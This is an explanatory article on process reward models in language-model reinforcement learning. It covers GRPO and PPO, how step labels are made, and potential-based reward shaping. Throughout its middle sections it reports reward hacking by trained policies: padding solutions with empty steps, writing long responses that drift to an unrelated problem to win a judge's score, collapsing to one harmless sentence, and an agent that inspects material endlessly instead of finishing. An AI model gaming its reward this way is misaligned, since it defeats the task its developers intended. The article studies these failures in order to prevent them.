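# Correcting process reward models to reduce reward hacking in language model reinforcement learning

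## Step-level rewards in language model training

A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that scores each step of a language model's reasoning. Developers add these scores to the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model produces many solutions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of solution that received higher rewards. Step scores give more detailed feedback than a single score for the final answer. But if they add up to more than the reward for a correct answer, training favours solutions that accumulate step scores over solutions that are correct. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model increases its training reward while doing worse at the intended task. Researchers have proposed several corrections to the step scores.

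### Policies, responses and returns

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. A *response* is one complete solution to a prompt, including the reasoning steps and the final answer. Many papers call this a "trajectory" or "rollout".

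The boundary between one reasoning step and the next is a matter of convention. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, mention rule-based detectors, strict output formats and special separator tokens as ways to mark it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list the choice of unit as one difficulty in building a PRM, because the layout of reasoning varies so much between models. The choice matters because when every step has a score, the number of steps affects the total.

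The sum of all rewards that a response receives is its *return*, $R$. The sum from position $t$ onward is the *reward-to-go*, $G_t$:

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad G_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Textbook reinforcement learning shrinks later rewards by a discount factor. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set that factor to 1 for language models, so a reward counts in full however late it comes. The simplest training rule, REINFORCE, samples a response and then changes the log-probability of each token in proportion to its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token onward. Earlier rewards are excluded because the token could not have influenced them.

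This rule is noisy. On an easy prompt, nearly every response earns some reward, so the rule makes good and mediocre responses alike more likely. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average reward from the same point. The difference, called the *advantage*, measures how much better this token turned out than the policy's average. Wang and colleagues show that a baseline that depends only on the text so far leaves the expected update unchanged. A good baseline also reduces the update's variance considerably.

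### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the return from each point in a response, and uses those predictions to compute a separate advantage for every token. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy by ignoring any gain from changing a token's probability beyond a set ratio.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, and the group itself supplies the baseline. If response $i$ has total reward $R_i$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

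$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives this same advantage. The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}J_i\Big], \qquad J_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\big(M_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big)$$

where $M_{i,t}$ is the smaller of two products:

$$M_{i,t}=\min\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big)$$

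Here $L_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of its $t$-th token's probability under the policy being trained to that token's probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping removes any gain from moving this ratio outside the range $1\pm\varepsilon$ in the direction of the advantage. $D_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has drifted from a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that drift.

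GRPO compares each response only with the others in its group. A response with return 5 becomes more likely if the others average 2 and less likely if they average 8. When all responses in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

### One reward at the end

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a *verifier*, a program or model that checks the final answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running generated code against tests. The *outcome reward* is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if not.

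Such a reward is sparse because a response may run to thousands of tokens but is scored only once, at the end. The reward-to-go is then identical at every position, so training reinforces a blunder in the middle of a correct response along with everything else. It also lowers the probability of every step in a wrong response, even if nine of its ten steps were sound. The problem is worse on hard prompts, because if all sampled responses fail, their rewards are identical and GRPO has no learning signal. Some training pipelines discard such prompts.

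### What a process reward model outputs

A PRM takes the prompt and the reasoning up to some step and outputs a score for that step, usually a probability between 0 and 1 that the step is right. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe a common construction. They insert a marker after each step, run the whole solution through a language model, and replace the layer that would predict the next word with a small network that outputs two numbers, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". A standard function turns the pair into a probability. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the probabilities $p_k$ and the step labels $c_k$, which are 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one:

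$$L=-\sum_{k}\big(c_k\log p_k+(1-c_k)\log(1-p_k)\big)$$

Liu and colleagues distinguish PRMs trained on labels of a step's *correctness* from PRMs trained on labels of its *value*, meaning the chance that the solution will reach the correct answer from there. These labels can easily differ, since a true statement may not help solve the problem and a capable model may recover from a false one.

PRMs have a good record at choosing among finished solutions. Liu and colleagues report an experiment in which a PRM chose among 1,860 GPT-4 solutions to each problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Its choices were correct 78.2 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for a learned model that scored only whole solutions. Selection is less demanding of a PRM than training, though, because the solutions already exist and do not change in response to its scores.

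### Where the step labels come from

People are the most direct source of step-level labels. The labellers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was appropriate, correct and easy to check, and a positive step also made progress. Labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to it. In the first phase, they could write their own step when all the candidate steps were bad, and this often led to long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. The second phase used complete solutions generated in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

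Labelling schemes differ in how they treat the steps after an error. For *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators marked the first significant error, and every later step counted as incorrect. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a step that corrects an earlier mistake can count as good. *VersaPRM* also labels steps that are correct but redundant as "OK". A developer who converts these labels into a single number must choose a value for "OK" steps, and any positive value rewards padding.

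Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) presented a method for labelling steps without annotators. It scores a step by its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model completes the solution several times from the end of that step, and the score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) gives an example. The task is to compute 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. The first step gives 3x as 153,770, which is 100 too low. Llama-3-8B then writes ten continuations, and the step's score is the share that reach the correct total, 335,306. A continuation that recomputes 3x and reaches this total raises the faulty step's score, so the score is a value label in the sense above.

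Turning the share of successful continuations into a yes-or-no label requires a threshold. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) judges a step by its score relative to the text before it, but uses a flat cut-off of 0.5 for a first step or one that follows a prefix from which no continuation succeeded. Human reviewers upheld 404 of 450 labels made this way. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since a seven-step response needs seventy continuations at ten per step. Each prompt also needs a known answer.

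GRPO contains a version of the same estimate. When several responses in a group share their opening steps, their average outcome is in effect a sampled score for that opening. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, the GRPO objective is equivalent to one with a sampling-based PRM built in. Outcome-only training therefore takes more account of individual steps than the formula implies, but only where the sampled responses overlap.

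A third source of step labels is another model. For *PRO-Step* (2026), the reasoning model QwQ-32B labelled the steps of a system that searches documents before it answers, and human auditors agreed with 84 per cent of its step labels on a sample of 50 responses. In mathematics, formal proof checkers can label the steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line in the proof language Lean, and a step whose line fails the checker counts as wrong. One mathematically sound step failed because its Lean line named a library lemma in a form the installed version did not accept. Gadetsky and colleagues use no labels, relying instead on the probabilities that a language model gives to the symbols "+" and "−" after each step.

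### Adding the two rewards

The usual way to train on both signals is to add them. In the notation of this section, with outcome reward $o$, step scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$ and a weight $\alpha$, the return in the objective that Gao and colleagues write down is

$$R=o+\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

and their objective also subtracts the penalty for drift from the reference model. Step scores in this role are a *shaping reward*, an extra reward whose purpose is to guide learning towards the outcome that matters.

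Results from training on step scores are mixed. In *Math-Shepherd*, PPO with step-by-step rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they do not isolate what the step scores added beyond an outcome reward. Gao and colleagues tested this using PPO on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Training with raw PRM scores gave lower accuracy than training with the outcome reward alone, because the policy learned to pad its solutions. Liu and colleagues write that whether reinforcement learning needs PRMs is still debated, and they leave open whether the failures are fundamental or come from poor implementation.

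### Four responses to one prompt

A small example shows how the sum goes wrong. A policy samples four responses to one prompt. Each good step scores +1, each bad step scores −1, and the weight is 1. Response B starts with a mistake and then repairs it, while response C reasons well for six steps and fails on the seventh.

| Response | Final answer | Step scores | Outcome reward | Return | GRPO advantage, outcome reward only | GRPO advantage, full return |
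|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 4 | +1 | +0.65 |
| B | correct | −1, +1, +1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −0.09 |
| C | wrong | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, −1 | 0 | 5 | −1 | +1.03 |
| D | wrong | −1, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1.59 |

C is a false positive of this reward because it is wrong but has the highest return in its group. GRPO therefore raises its probability more than that of any other response. B is correct but has a slightly negative advantage, so it becomes less likely. Crediting each step with its reward-to-go does not help, because the reward-to-go of the opening step is 5 for C, 4 for A and 2 for B.

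This can happen even when every step label is correct. Six of C's steps may be sound, and adding up their rewards lets them outweigh a correct answer.

Lowering the weight $\alpha$ works for these four responses but can fail when wrong responses are longer. A earns $1+3\alpha$ and C earns $5\alpha$, so C overtakes A only when $\alpha$ exceeds one half. But at a weight of 0.1, a wrong response with fifteen good steps followed by a bad one earns 1.4, while A earns 1.3. For any positive weight, a long enough wrong response can outscore A. In GRPO, lowering the weight has no effect on the advantages when all responses in a group are wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\alpha$ and only the step scores matter.

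Discarding the step scores would also lose useful information. The outcome reward gives C and D the same score, although C came within a step of a solution and D made no progress, and a policy that cannot yet solve a problem needs that information. But even the milder effect of ranking A above B changes the task, because the two tie for best under the outcome reward. The problem is to use step scores to guide learning without letting them determine which response is best.

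## How a model exploits step scores

In the example above, a wrong response gets the highest summed step score. The policy may never sample such a response, and training can only reinforce responses it samples. In several experiments, though, training did reinforce such responses, and the policies ended up padding their solutions, writing fluent nonsense or never giving an answer.

### What counts as reward hacking

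Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares the *proxy* reward, which training maximises, with the *true* reward, which measures what the developer wants. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

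$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return, and the proxy is *unhackable*. Here the true reward is the outcome reward, assuming the verifier makes no mistakes, and the proxy is the outcome reward plus the step scores. The proxy in the earlier example is hackable because a policy that always writes response C, which is wrong, has a proxy return of 5, while one that always writes response A, which is right, has a proxy return of only 4.

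Unhackability is a very demanding standard. Skalse and colleagues show that over all policies that choose at random, as language models do, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant (leaving aside the trivial case where both rank all policies alike). The example remains hackable even without C. A policy that always writes B is always right and has a return of 2. A policy that writes A nine times in ten and D otherwise has a higher average return, 3.4, but is right only 90 per cent of the time, even though A and B, the correct responses, both outscore D. Corrections to step scores therefore aim for a weaker standard, that the policy with the *highest* return should always be right.

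*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition with two conditions. The proxy must have been a reasonable target in the first place, because a reward unrelated to the task is merely a bad reward. There must also be a threshold below which the true reward counts as too low. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the result formally. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it is hackable if the policy $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ that maximises it does worse than the reference:

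$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}})<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For a language model, the natural reference is the model before reinforcement learning. Both definitions are useful below because some policies lost accuracy during training but still ended more accurate than they started.

A model can hack a proxy reward even when that reward correlates with the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured this correlation over 30 episodes per policy, early in training and at the point of highest proxy reward, and found hacking despite a significant positive correlation. The correlation depends on the policy's outputs, which change during training.

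Accuracy also falls during training for reasons other than reward hacking. Each update uses a limited sample of responses, so accuracy rises and falls randomly from one checkpoint to the next. In reward hacking, the training reward rises over many updates while accuracy falls or stays flat, and the responses show a recognisable pattern that explains the gap.

### Padding with empty steps

The simplest exploit is to write more steps. In the Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct experiment described earlier, Gao and colleagues trained the model on questions from the MathInstruct dataset and tested it on questions from MATH. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score. They measured accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

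| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 24.90 |
| Outcome reward | 30.58 |
| Outcome reward + one learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 |
| Outcome reward + raw step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16 |
| Outcome reward + standardised step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66 |
| Outcome reward + standardised step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36 |

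After one pass through the training questions with raw step scores, the model had lost more than half its original accuracy, which put it far enough below its starting point to meet the stricter threshold as well. Standardising the step scores delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a developer who stopped after two epochs would have seen only a slightly disappointing result.

When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained policy wrote headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 without containing any mathematics. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji. The response's total return was 146.42. Each step can earn at most 1 and a correct answer adds 5, so the response must have had at least 142 steps.

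Summing such scores rewards padding because a probability is never negative. One step in that response consisted of the word "nothing". Its score of 0.13 marks it as probably wrong, but it still added 0.13 to the return, whereas a bad step in the earlier example subtracted a point. Six steps at 0.93 add more than a correct answer does, and only the maximum response length limits the total. Training also included a penalty for drifting from the reference model, but this did not prevent the collapse.

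The PRM's training labels probably contributed. A larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one reached the right answer. An empty step after sound reasoning passes this test easily, because a continuation can still reach the answer from the earlier steps.

Gao and colleagues checked the diagnosis by padding correct solutions. They either added steps such as "Step done." at the end or repeated a step from the middle. Both changes produced far higher returns than the originals received. Dividing the step scores by the number of steps, or subtracting a penalty for each step, still favoured some forms of repetition. With enough copies of the closing sentence, the padded solution again scored higher than the original.

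The whole-solution score in the table also came from a learned model, but each response received it only once, so extra steps could not multiply it. Training with this score matched the accuracy of training on the outcome reward alone, which suggests that summing step scores caused the problem. Gao and colleagues' remedies, Clip and Delta, therefore limit the total a response can receive.

### Long answers under a rubric judge

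A bounded score can fail too. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on scores from a judge, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, with no outcome reward. The judge received the problem, a reference solution and the policy's response. It analysed the response step by step against a rubric (a written list of grading criteria) and gave a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Tan and colleagues call the judge a process reward model, although it does not score steps separately.

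Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose normally to 44.0 per cent over the first 300 training steps. Then responses grew much longer while accuracy stalled. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 per cent within 100 steps as the judge's average score approached its maximum of 1. Responses reached about 6,500 tokens.

A run trained on the outcome reward alone also declined in accuracy, but with no sign of an exploit. Its accuracy peaked at 46.3 per cent at step 750 and fell to 43.0 per cent by step 1,090. Its training reward levelled off, and the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to this loss of signal.

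Tan and colleagues suggest that the collapse under the judge began with the judge's mistakes. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and the judge gives 1 to an overlong one and 0 to the rest, the GRPO formula assigns the overlong response an advantage of +2.65. Later samples then contain more overlong responses, which lead to more such mistakes. Tan and colleagues say only that their observations are consistent with this loop, but length rose before accuracy collapsed, which supports it.

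One problem given to the collapsed policy asks for all positive integers $n$ such that $n^2+1$ divides $n!+1$. All three sampled responses began sensibly, but the policy could not finish the problem. After 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, all three responses switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved it correctly and gave that exercise's answer, 2. The policy trained on the outcome reward solved the original problem in all three attempts, using about half as many tokens. On an easier problem, the collapsed policy was still right every time, though one response ran to 3,291 tokens.

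The judge's rubric required a score of 0 for a solution that does not address the problem. The judge was also fairly reliable on responses from the untrained model, giving the same score as a majority of three human annotators on 91.2 per cent of a sample of 500. Agreement was 94.6 per cent on the 332 responses with correct answers, which implies about 85 per cent on the 168 with wrong ones. Generous scores do the most damage on responses with wrong answers, and training then produced many more of these.

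An outcome reward would have reduced what the model gained from the vector exercise, but it does not cancel out every bad signal added to it. In a control run, Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's score with response length, standardised it within each group and added it to the outcome advantage. Accuracy ended at 1.7 per cent. *PAPO*'s own method gives process credit only to responses with correct answers.

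### Gathering evidence without finishing

Agents that use tools can fail by not submitting anything. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent called tools to inspect frames and sound, and had to deliver a file within 100 turns. It had to choose shots in Content Selection tasks, order them in Narrative Sequencing, trim them in Rough Cut, and add sound and transitions in Fine Cut.

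The language model Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn +1, 0 or −1. The outcome reward for the finished edit, between 0 and 1, came from automatic checks, a different model or both. Zhao and colleagues standardised the turn scores across attempts at the same task at the same turn number, multiplied the result by 0.5 and added it to the outcome advantage. Extra turns therefore do not simply add to a total, which was the arithmetic behind the collapse that Gao and colleagues reported.

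The process reward nevertheless kept rising while the outcome reward declined after update 30 of 50. Results on 81 held-out tasks show what the agent had learned to do:

| | Before training | Outcome reward only | Outcome + turn scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 |
| Tool calls per task | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit (per cent) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 44.1 |
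| Score, Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 |
| Score, Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 |
| Score, all tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 |

The agent kept looking at material and often ran out of budget before committing to a result. On Narrative Sequencing, where it only had to put a set of clips in order, it averaged 84.6 turns, compared with 32.3 with the outcome reward alone.

The judge's scoring rules may explain this. A turn earned +1 for new information relevant to the task, a verified correction or an edit that clearly advanced the work. Routine file operations earned 0, and a valid output file was not enough for credit. An agent could therefore earn more by inspecting another frame than by writing the file that ended the task. The rule against repetition applied only when the agent ran the same command three turns in a row with the same output, so it did not cover slightly varied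 repeats. Zhao and colleagues more tentatively suggest that the process reward encouraged useful habits early on, and that continued training made the agent overuse them.

Fine Cut is an exception. The untrained agent already needed about 87 turns there, and adding turn scores gave a better result than training on the outcome reward alone. The judge's scores evidently contained useful information about long tasks, so Zhao and colleagues reduced the scores' weight to zero partway through training instead of dropping them from the start.

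Whether this run counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Across all tasks, the agent finished above its starting score, so the run does not meet the stricter definition, although it does on Content Selection alone. The run fits Skalse and colleagues' definition because the proxy and the true reward moved in opposite directions late in training. Zhao and colleagues ran each setting with a single training seed, so the exact figures could change, but noise is unlikely to explain a rise in cut-off attempts from 0.3 to 44.1 per cent.

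### Style, logic and training on the score alone

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested how PRM scores changed when GPT-4o altered mathematical solutions or the questions paired with them. Some edits changed only the wording, while others broke the logic. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B.

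| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Pair the solution with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

A good PRM should give about the same score after the first two edits and a lower score after the three that break the logic. Both PRMs' scores hold steady when only the wording changes, but they respond unevenly to broken logic. The Skywork PRM's score barely changes when an unfounded assumption is added, and the Qwen PRM's score is almost the same when the question is hidden. The results for unrelated questions are hard to interpret because Tiwari and colleagues' description conflicts with their averages. They write that the Skywork PRM reliably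 penalises the mismatch, with changes clustering near −0.8, and that the Qwen PRM mostly misses it, but the averages suggest the opposite.

They conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen PRM, because its scores fell sharply after changes to the numbers. They also found that inputs designed to deceive a PRM can raise its score for flawed reasoning, although some PRMs resist this much better than others.

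Next they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, using PRM scores as the only reward. A response's reward was its last step score in the run with a smaller Skywork PRM, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and its lowest step score in the run with the Qwen PRM. Neither run summed the step scores.

With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. The policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its responses to problems from the 2025 competition, leaving the mathematics unchanged. The untrained policy scored 0.246 on these problems and the trained one 0.641, but the rephrased responses scored 0.472. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent. The remaining 57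 per cent is unlikely to have come from better reasoning, because so few answers were right.

In the first test, rephrasing ordinary solutions had almost no effect on PRM scores, but in the later test, rephrasing solutions from a policy trained against a PRM had a large effect. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used Skywork PRMs of different sizes, but it suggests that a test on ordinary text can miss a weakness that training exposes.

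With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had collapsed to a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is high. When the lowest score determines the reward, adding a step cannot raise the reward but can lower it, so the safest response is one that doesn't attempt the problem.

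Both runs show that these PRM scores can rise almost to their maximum without the model getting any better at mathematics. They are weaker evidence that training on PRM scores destroys an ability the model already had, because both started from a small model on very hard problems, where accuracy had little room to fall.

### Length, style and failure to finish

In all these experiments, the policy produced outputs that scored well without bringing it closer to a correct result. The form of the exploit depended largely on how the scores were combined into the reward. Summing positive scores led to hundreds of empty steps, while taking the minimum led to a single harmless sentence. A length penalty strong enough to stop the padding would favor that sentence even more. In trailer editing, the agent's long sessions resulted from which actions earned credit.

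The experiments also differ in how much they show about adding step scores to an outcome reward. Gao and colleagues included an outcome reward, as did Zhao and colleagues, and in both cases the policies still went wrong. The judge-only run in *PAPO* and the training runs in *Reward Under Attack* had no outcome reward, so they show which wrong responses a scorer will accept, but not whether a reward for correct answers would have outweighed the scores those responses received.

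Capping a response's total score would remove the incentive to add empty steps, but it would not make the scores trustworthy. Tan and colleagues' judge never gave a response more than 1, and the policy still learned to fill its solutions with an exercise about vectors.

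## When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

A more ambitious approach than capping the step scores is to design the added reward so that it provably cannot change which policies are best. The main theorem, from 1999, applies almost directly to language models trained on step scores, as long as the added reward treats the end of a response correctly.

### The set of optimal policies

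In the theory, a policy chooses an *action* in a *state*. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next step. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, the optimal policies are those that no other policy beats:

$$\Pi^*(R)=\{\pi : J_R(\pi)\ge J_R(\pi')\ \text{for every policy } \pi'\}$$

This set usually contains many policies. If the four responses in the earlier example were the only possible ones, any policy that writes only A, only B, or a mix of the two would be optimal under the outcome reward.

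A shaping reward $F$ is *optimality-preserving* if $\Pi^*(R+F)=\Pi^*(R)$, meaning that adding $F$ neither removes a policy from the optimal set nor adds one. The raw step scores do both, because they make the only optimal policy the one that always writes C, which is wrong. Preservation is somewhat stricter than accuracy requires, since a reward that made A the only optimal choice would also fail, even though the resulting policy would always be right.

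### Rewards that cancel

Bonuses for progress led to reward hacking well before language models. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move loses 1 point and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back earns a net 1 point, so the agent can collect points forever by repeating the two moves.

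Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, removed this incentive. They give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and reward each move from $s$ to $s'$ by the change in potential:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 for language models. In the bicycle example, a move away from the goal now loses an extra 3 points, so going forward and back loses 2 points.

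The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a response passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_K$, where $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_K$ is the finished response. The added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^K\Phi(s_K)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The policy cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. If $\Phi(s_K)=0$, the added rewards change the return of every response to that prompt by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. They therefore change every policy's average return by the same amount too, and the best policies stay the best.

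The added reward also leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), which trace a similar result back to Porteus in 1975, point out that a nearly optimal policy stays equally close to optimal. Under the earlier definition of hacking, this is the trivial case in which the proxy and the true reward rank all policies alike.

Such a reward also removes the incentive to pad, since extra steps cannot raise the total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Individual moves around the loop can receive positive reward, but repeating it cannot raise the return. Ordinary bonuses lack this protection, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a bonus given only once per milestone can change which behaviour scores best.

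The proof does not require the potential to be accurate. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress scores as potentials and conclude that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the set of optimal policies. The potential can also change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), so a developer could keep improving the scorer.

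### What happens at the end of a response

In an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1, the term $\gamma^K\Phi(s_K)$ shrinks to zero. But a language model's response ends, and with $\gamma=1$ the full potential of the last state is added to the return. The policy controls how the response ends, so it can raise its return by ending on text with a high potential.

To illustrate the problem, suppose a scorer rates the text so far from 0 to 4, and these ratings serve as the potential. There are two responses, each with one reasoning step followed by a final answer.

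| Response | Rating of the prompt, after the reasoning step, after the answer | Outcome reward | Return, final rating kept | Return, last added reward set to 0 | Return, final rating set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0, 3, 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If the final ratings stay in place, the wrong response wins by 4 to 3. Setting the final *rating* to zero fixes this, because the last step then subtracts whatever the reasoning step earned, 1 point from the correct response and 3 from the wrong one, and only the outcome reward remains. If the last added *reward* is set to zero instead, the wrong response still wins, because the total then equals the rating one step earlier, which is also higher for the wrong response.

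Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived this condition after finding that his earlier proposal, a zero reward for the last move, did not solve the problem. In his example, an agent can finish in a state with reward 0 and potential 1,000 or one with reward 100 and potential 10. It prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. The condition applies to any state where an episode stops, so a response cut off at the maximum length also needs a final potential of zero.

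Hounwanou and colleagues tested their claim on a task with three states, and the best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried. Their proof assumes an endless task, but the values they report imply that the task stops at a goal whose potential is not always zero. The added reward can then change the best policy. For example, with their discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of −5 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, reaching the goal would return −3.15, while moving back and forth forever would return about −0.47.

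Raw step scores are potential-based rewards, except that the potential isn't set to zero at the end of the response. The state contains all the text so far, so the running total of step scores is a function of the state and can serve as the potential. Each step score is then the change in potential. For response C, the potential climbs from 0 to 6 and finishes at 5. Setting it to zero at the end would subtract 5 points from C, 3 from A and 1 from B, and add 2 to D. Both correct responses would then have a return of 1, and both wrong ones a return of 0. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a family of corrections, relies on this kind of cancellation.

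### Rewards that depend on the choice

Equal totals are enough to preserve the best policies, but they are not necessary. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, the paper that introduced the ADOPS correction, give a more general condition. Let $Q_o(s,a)$ be the average outcome reward if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. Let $Q_F(s,a)$ be the average total of added rewards over the same continuation. In every state $s$ there must be a value $V(s)$ such that

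$$Q_o(s,a)+Q_F(s,a)=V(s)\quad\text{if } a \text{ is optimal}$$

$$Q_o(s,a)+Q_F(s,a)<V(s)\quad\text{otherwise}$$

"Optimal" here refers to the outcome reward alone, and the condition must hold whichever optimal policy generates the continuation. All the originally optimal actions must tie, and every other action must stay strictly below them. If another action tied with them, some policies that were not originally optimal would become optimal.

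Potential-based rewards meet the condition by making $Q_F$ the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The general condition also allows $Q_F$ to vary between actions. Forbes and colleagues give the example of adding the outcome reward a second time. A correct response then returns 2 and a wrong one returns 0, which leaves the best policies unchanged. The added reward totals 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A potential that ends at zero can't produce this difference, because it gives all responses to a prompt the same total.

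This is consistent with the 1999 paper, which proved that the potential form is necessary as well as sufficient. That result sets aside positive scaling of the original reward, such as doubling the outcome reward. It also concerns rewards that must be safe without further assumptions about the environment, whereas a developer with a verifier can use knowledge of which finished responses are correct. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) had already described the full set of reward changes that preserve optimality in a given environment, and potential-based rewards are only part of it.

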